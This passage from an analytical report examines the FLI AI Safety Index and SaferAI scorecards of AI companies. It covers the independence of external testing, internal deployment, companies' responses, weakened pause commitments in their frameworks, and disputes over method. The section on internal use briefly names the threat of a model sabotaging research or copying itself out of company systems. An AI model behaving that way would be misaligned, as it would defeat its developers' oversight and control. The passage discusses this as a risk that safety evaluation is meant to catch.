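FLI's finding is therefore narrower than it sounds. Trials with people are slow, so a company that releases several models a year could reasonably rely on results from a similar earlier model. It would then need to explain why those results still apply, particularly if the new model is more capable.

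#### Independence

The July 2026 sheet lists independent review as "Not Mentioned" for all nine companies. Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor will check whether a company has complied with its framework obligations, so a company could pass by running every test it promised, even if the tests were poor.

External testing is more common, but reviewers questioned how independent it is. Google DeepMind pays its testers, and OpenAI offers to pay all of its own, though some decline. Both companies say that payment never depends on the findings. Payment alone seems a weak objection, since companies in other industries pay their auditors too, and SB 315 allows it as long as the fee doesn't depend on the outcome. The companies' control over publication matters more. Testers need OpenAI's approval to publish pre-release results,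 and OpenAI has the final say on what goes into the system card. Google DeepMind writes its own summary of what its testers found. The UK institute may publish its findings on Opus 4.7, but only after Anthropic has reviewed and possibly redacted them. Testers also get little time. The longest continuous access that OpenAI or Google DeepMind gave any tester was between two and three weeks.

#### Use inside the company

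A model can do harm before its release if a company's staff use it widely, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's systems. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (FLI) that outsiders finished testing only after broad internal use had begun, so until then it had to rely mainly on its own tests. FLI's grading sheet shows that Meta also disclosed its timing, and that Meta's external tests were complete before broad internal use, although FLI wrote that only OpenAI had disclosed this information. The sheet gives no timing for Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so they may share the practice for which OpenAI drew criticism.

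### Limits that FLI acknowledges

FLI depends mostly on what companies disclose, which it can't verify, and it admits that it often can't distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice. For example, reviewers placed Google DeepMind slightly behind the other leaders because its model card was less detailed. The card for Gemini 3.1 Pro refers readers to a report on the previous model, Gemini 3 Pro, for much of the detail. Google DeepMind may have tested the newer model just as thoroughly and written less about it, or it may have tested less. Similarly, an F for Alibaba could mean that the company runs no serious tests, or that it runs them but keeps them private.

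Some indicators are designed to reward disclosure. A company that worked hard on elicitation but described it in one sentence would do badly on the elicitation indicator. FLI acknowledges that the experts' backgrounds shape their judgments and that letting them choose their own weights makes the grades less consistent.

FLI picks indicators with enough public evidence to tell companies apart, so it leaves out some very important practices. For example, it does not grade how well companies protect their models from theft, because companies rarely disclose what they spend on it.

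## How the companies responded and what they dispute

### What companies have said

Companies have said little in public about either scorecard. Chow's article on SaferAI's first ratings quotes none of them. When FLI released its first index two months later, TIME asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI for comment, and none responded.

Google DeepMind made the most pointed reply by a leading company in July 2025, when both organisations published new editions on the same day. It told TIME that the reports "don't take into account all of Google DeepMind's AI safety efforts" and that its approach went well beyond what they captured. In the statement as TIME printed it, the company did not address Campos's comment to the magazine that Google's release of Gemini 2.5 without safety information was an "egregious failure". Anthropic did not immediately respond.

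More companies replied in December 2025, but only in general terms. OpenAI said it rigorously tests its models, including with independent experts (The Independent, *‘Most harmful’ AI revealed in new safety study*), and shares its frameworks and evaluations (The American Bazaar). Google pointed to its framework and promised to keep innovating on safety "at pace with capabilities". xAI replied "Legacy media lies", apparently an automated response (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows*, 2025). None of the three companies disputed a particular grade in these statements. The coverage includes no statement from Meta or Anthropic, which is a little surprising for Anthropic, since it came first every time.

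Mistral, which came last in July 2026, told Axios that the index penalises open-source efforts (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). Mistral publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so customers can alter a model and build in the safety controls they need. It also argued that letting a handful of companies decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone is itself a risk, and that open models are a check on it.

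Mistral has a point about the indicator that covers whether a company prevents users from removing safeguards by fine-tuning, which is very hard once anyone can download the weights. But the Future of Life Institute gives other reasons for Mistral's F. The company has no published framework or governance structure, its models did badly on safety benchmarks, and its leaders "consistently" downplay the risks of frontier AI. A company can write a framework and test for dangerous capabilities whether or not it releases weights. Testing before release arguably matters more for an open model, because the company can't withdraw it afterward. Z.ai and Alibaba also release open models, and both scored more than twice as high as Mistral overall, though both still got only a D-.

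### Who answered FLI's survey

The Future of Life Institute's survey lets companies give the panel information they haven't published. The first survey had 85 questions. According to the institute, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) answered it, OpenAI declined, and the other three companies only pointed to already public material. Participation has since grown, mostly among the leading companies.

| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
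|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public sources only | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Declined | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Public sources only | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Public sources only | No | No | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Z.ai | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | – | No | No | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | No | No |
| Mistral AI | – | – | – | No |
| **Total** | **2 of 6** | **3 of 7** | **5 of 8** | **5 of 9** |

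FLI's press release for the December 2025 edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), announced that five leading companies had taken part "for the first time". Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind were new, since OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu had submitted survey answers in July (Future of Life Institute, *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement*, 2025). In 2026 Meta answered for the first time and xAI, for the first time, did not, so the total stayed at five.

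FLI's president, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions" at companies, and said the higher participation "shows that they care". Tegmark has an interest in the index looking influential, and he gave no example of a decision it had changed. Companies also have a simpler reason to answer, because survey participation is one of the indicators for FLI's Information Sharing grade. In the first edition, FLI deducted a grade step from companies that didn't engage. A completed survey suggests that a company thinks the grade is worth some staff time, but it doesn't show that the company has changed how it tests its models.

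### How the frameworks changed

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute advised xAI to bring its draft framework up to the standard of Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Instead, xAI's final version a month later dropped the draft's specific capability thresholds. By July 2026 FLI's reviewers were calling xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding", because the company had no procedure linking a breach to a release decision.

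Google DeepMind's revisions are more mixed. It published version 2.0 of its framework in February 2025 and version 3.0 that September. The Future of Life Institute credits the updated framework with covering manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company. But it reports that Google DeepMind has in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions, and that it is unclear who could halt a release independently of the company's executives.

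Anthropic has twice loosened commitments that were about to become expensive or inconvenient. It first did so in May 2025, days before releasing its Claude 4 models. Campos told TIME that this was "very bad process" because Anthropic had removed commitments on insider threats (staff who might steal or sabotage a model) just as it was releasing models those commitments would have covered.

The second, larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic replaced its framework with version 3.0. The new version dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause unilaterally if it could not make a model safe enough. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. It will now consider a pause rather than commit to one, depending partly on what its competitors are doing.

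FLI's panel called this kind of change a "moving goalpost", and one reviewer said that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Reviewers also criticized OpenAI, whose framework lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, and said that Google DeepMind and Meta had backed away from their pause commitments too. The reviewers worry that each company can now cite the others as a reason not to stop.

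Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would achieve little, but the pause commitment was the most demanding part of its framework, and so the best evidence outsiders had of how seriously it took its own thresholds. If every company's pause depends on its rivals, nobody can predict from a company's framework what would make that company stop. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a coordinated pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has expressed support for one. However, the Future of Life Institute notes that companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would all have to stop at the same time on verifiable terms, and that the proposals don't define what would trigger a pause.

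Some companies improved over the same period. Meta ran more evaluations, brought in more outside testers and added provisions on loss of control to its framework. It rose from sixth to fourth in FLI's overall ranking between December 2025 and July 2026. xAI and Z.ai disclosed more about their testing in 2025 and got better grades for risk assessment that December, though neither kept all of that gain.

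### Whether the scorecards caused any of this

The best evidence that the scorecards had an effect concerns whistleblowing. In July 2025 OpenAI was the only company that had published its full whistleblowing policy, and FLI urged Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to do the same. A year later Anthropic had published its policy, and Google DeepMind and Meta had disclosed some details of theirs. In *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025), Tegmark cited Google's progress on whistleblowing as an improvement. Meta's extra evaluations also came after FLI had advised it to do more risk assessment and publish the results.

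That isn't enough to show that the scorecards caused the changes. Companies were also preparing for new laws, and FLI itself links the fuller frameworks of 2026 to approaching deadlines in the United States and the EU. A company that will soon be legally required to publish a framework has good reason to write a better one, whatever grade it gets. No public statement from a company attributes a change to either scorecard.

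Companies have also ignored much of what the reviewers asked for. The first panel wanted larger uplift trials and outside validation of risk assessments, and both were still largely missing in July 2026. FLI asked Zhipu to publish the framework it had promised at the Seoul summit and asked DeepSeek to write one. Neither company has done so.

The grades may not give companies much reason to keep their hardest promises. FLI raised its grade for Anthropic's framework from C+ in December 2025 to B- in July 2026, after Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Reviewers criticised that retreat but liked the new framework's detail and its provision for outside reviews.

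SaferAI's clearest influence has been on G42's framework, which it co-wrote. This shows that a company will take advice it asked SaferAI for, but it is little evidence of whether a bad rating persuades anyone.

### Disputes over what the scores mean

#### Disclosure and safety

In July 2025, Google DeepMind complained that reviewers had missed much of its safety work. SaferAI and FLI both accept that this can happen, since they can only grade what they can see. But Google DeepMind had not answered FLI's survey for that edition of the index, so it had passed up one chance to show the panel more. It answered the next survey, and its grade for risk assessment rose from C- to C+. It is unclear whether its answers were the reason, because most other companies' grades rose too.

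Supporters of the scorecards reply that private safety work can't reassure the public. Yoshua Bengio, who endorsed SaferAI's ratings and sat on FLI's first panel, told Chow, "We can't let them grade their own homework." That is a good argument for making companies show their evidence. A low grade means that outsiders have little reason to trust a company, but it doesn't prove that the company is dangerous.

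The problem is worse for Chinese companies. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged in July 2025 that it was scoring them on self-governance and information-sharing, norms that are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. It also acknowledged that China already regulated advanced AI. FLI now explains the Chinese rules to reviewers in its grading sheets, which makes the comparison fairer. But by FLI's account, the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek now largely reflect Chinese regulation, so they may reveal more about the government than about the companies.

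#### Standards from older industries

SaferAI draws on standards from nuclear power and aviation. One objection is that engineers understand how reactors fail and have decades of data on their parts, while nobody has a comparable record for advanced AI. Campos's answer, given to Chow, is that those industries also deal with very different objects from each other, yet they manage risk on very similar principles.

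The answer works well for governance, because a company can set up an independent risk committee without knowing exactly how a model might fail. It works less well for numerical estimates of risk. Stuart Russell, who sits on FLI's panel, wants companies to prove that the annual risk of losing control of AI is below one in a hundred million, in line with requirements for nuclear reactors. According to Russell, companies instead admit that the risk could be one in ten or even one in three. No one knows how to produce the proof Russell wants, so a panel that required it would have to fail every company. Russell would probably regard that as a reason not to build such systems yet. That is a serious position, but grades based on it wouldn't show which companies are more careful than others.

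#### Campaigning and funding

FLI isn't a neutral observer. In March 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause on the most advanced AI development, which companies largely ignored, according to Axios' *AI firms flunk existential risk planning, new report finds* (2025). In February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. Low grades support the case for regulation, and Tegmark uses them to make it, telling reporters that AI companies face fewer rules than sandwich shops. Axios also notes that several panellists, including Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, share FLI's concerns about advanced AI.

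Chow reports that SaferAI's main funders in 2024 were the nonprofit Founders Pledge and the investor Jaan Tallinn, who also co-founded FLI. The two scorecards therefore come from the same fairly small community of people who worry about catastrophic risk.

FLI's main defence is that it publishes its evidence, so companies can point out errors, though they have rarely done so in public. A shared outlook among the panellists also seems more likely to lower every grade than to change the companies' ranking. If the panel favoured companies with ties to FLI, xAI should have done better, since its owner, Elon Musk, supported FLI early on and signed the 2023 letter. The bias matters most for absolute grades. A panel of people who think the risks are modest might well have given Anthropic's testing a B+ instead of a C+.

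#### Rankings that disagree

In July 2025 SaferAI gave Meta 22% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gives Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The two companies look about equally careful in SaferAI's ratings, but Google DeepMind looks far ahead in AI Lab Watch's.

Most of the difference probably comes from what each one counts. SaferAI scores the commitments in a company's framework, and Meta's are worded more firmly than Google DeepMind's. AI Lab Watch looks at what companies do to prevent catastrophes, including their safety research, where Google DeepMind has done much more than Meta.

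FLI's grades for frameworks are a better check, because its panel uses SaferAI's indicators. In July 2025 the panel gave both Google DeepMind and Meta a D+, which matches SaferAI's near-tie. In December it gave Google DeepMind a C+ and Meta a D+, and by July 2026 the gap had narrowed, with Google DeepMind at a C and Meta at a C-. Both companies had revised their frameworks in the meantime, which may explain some of the change. But reviewers using the same indicators can evidently disagree with SaferAI about how much credit a firmly worded promise deserves, and Meta's two-point lead in SaferAI's ratings is too small to show that its framework is better.
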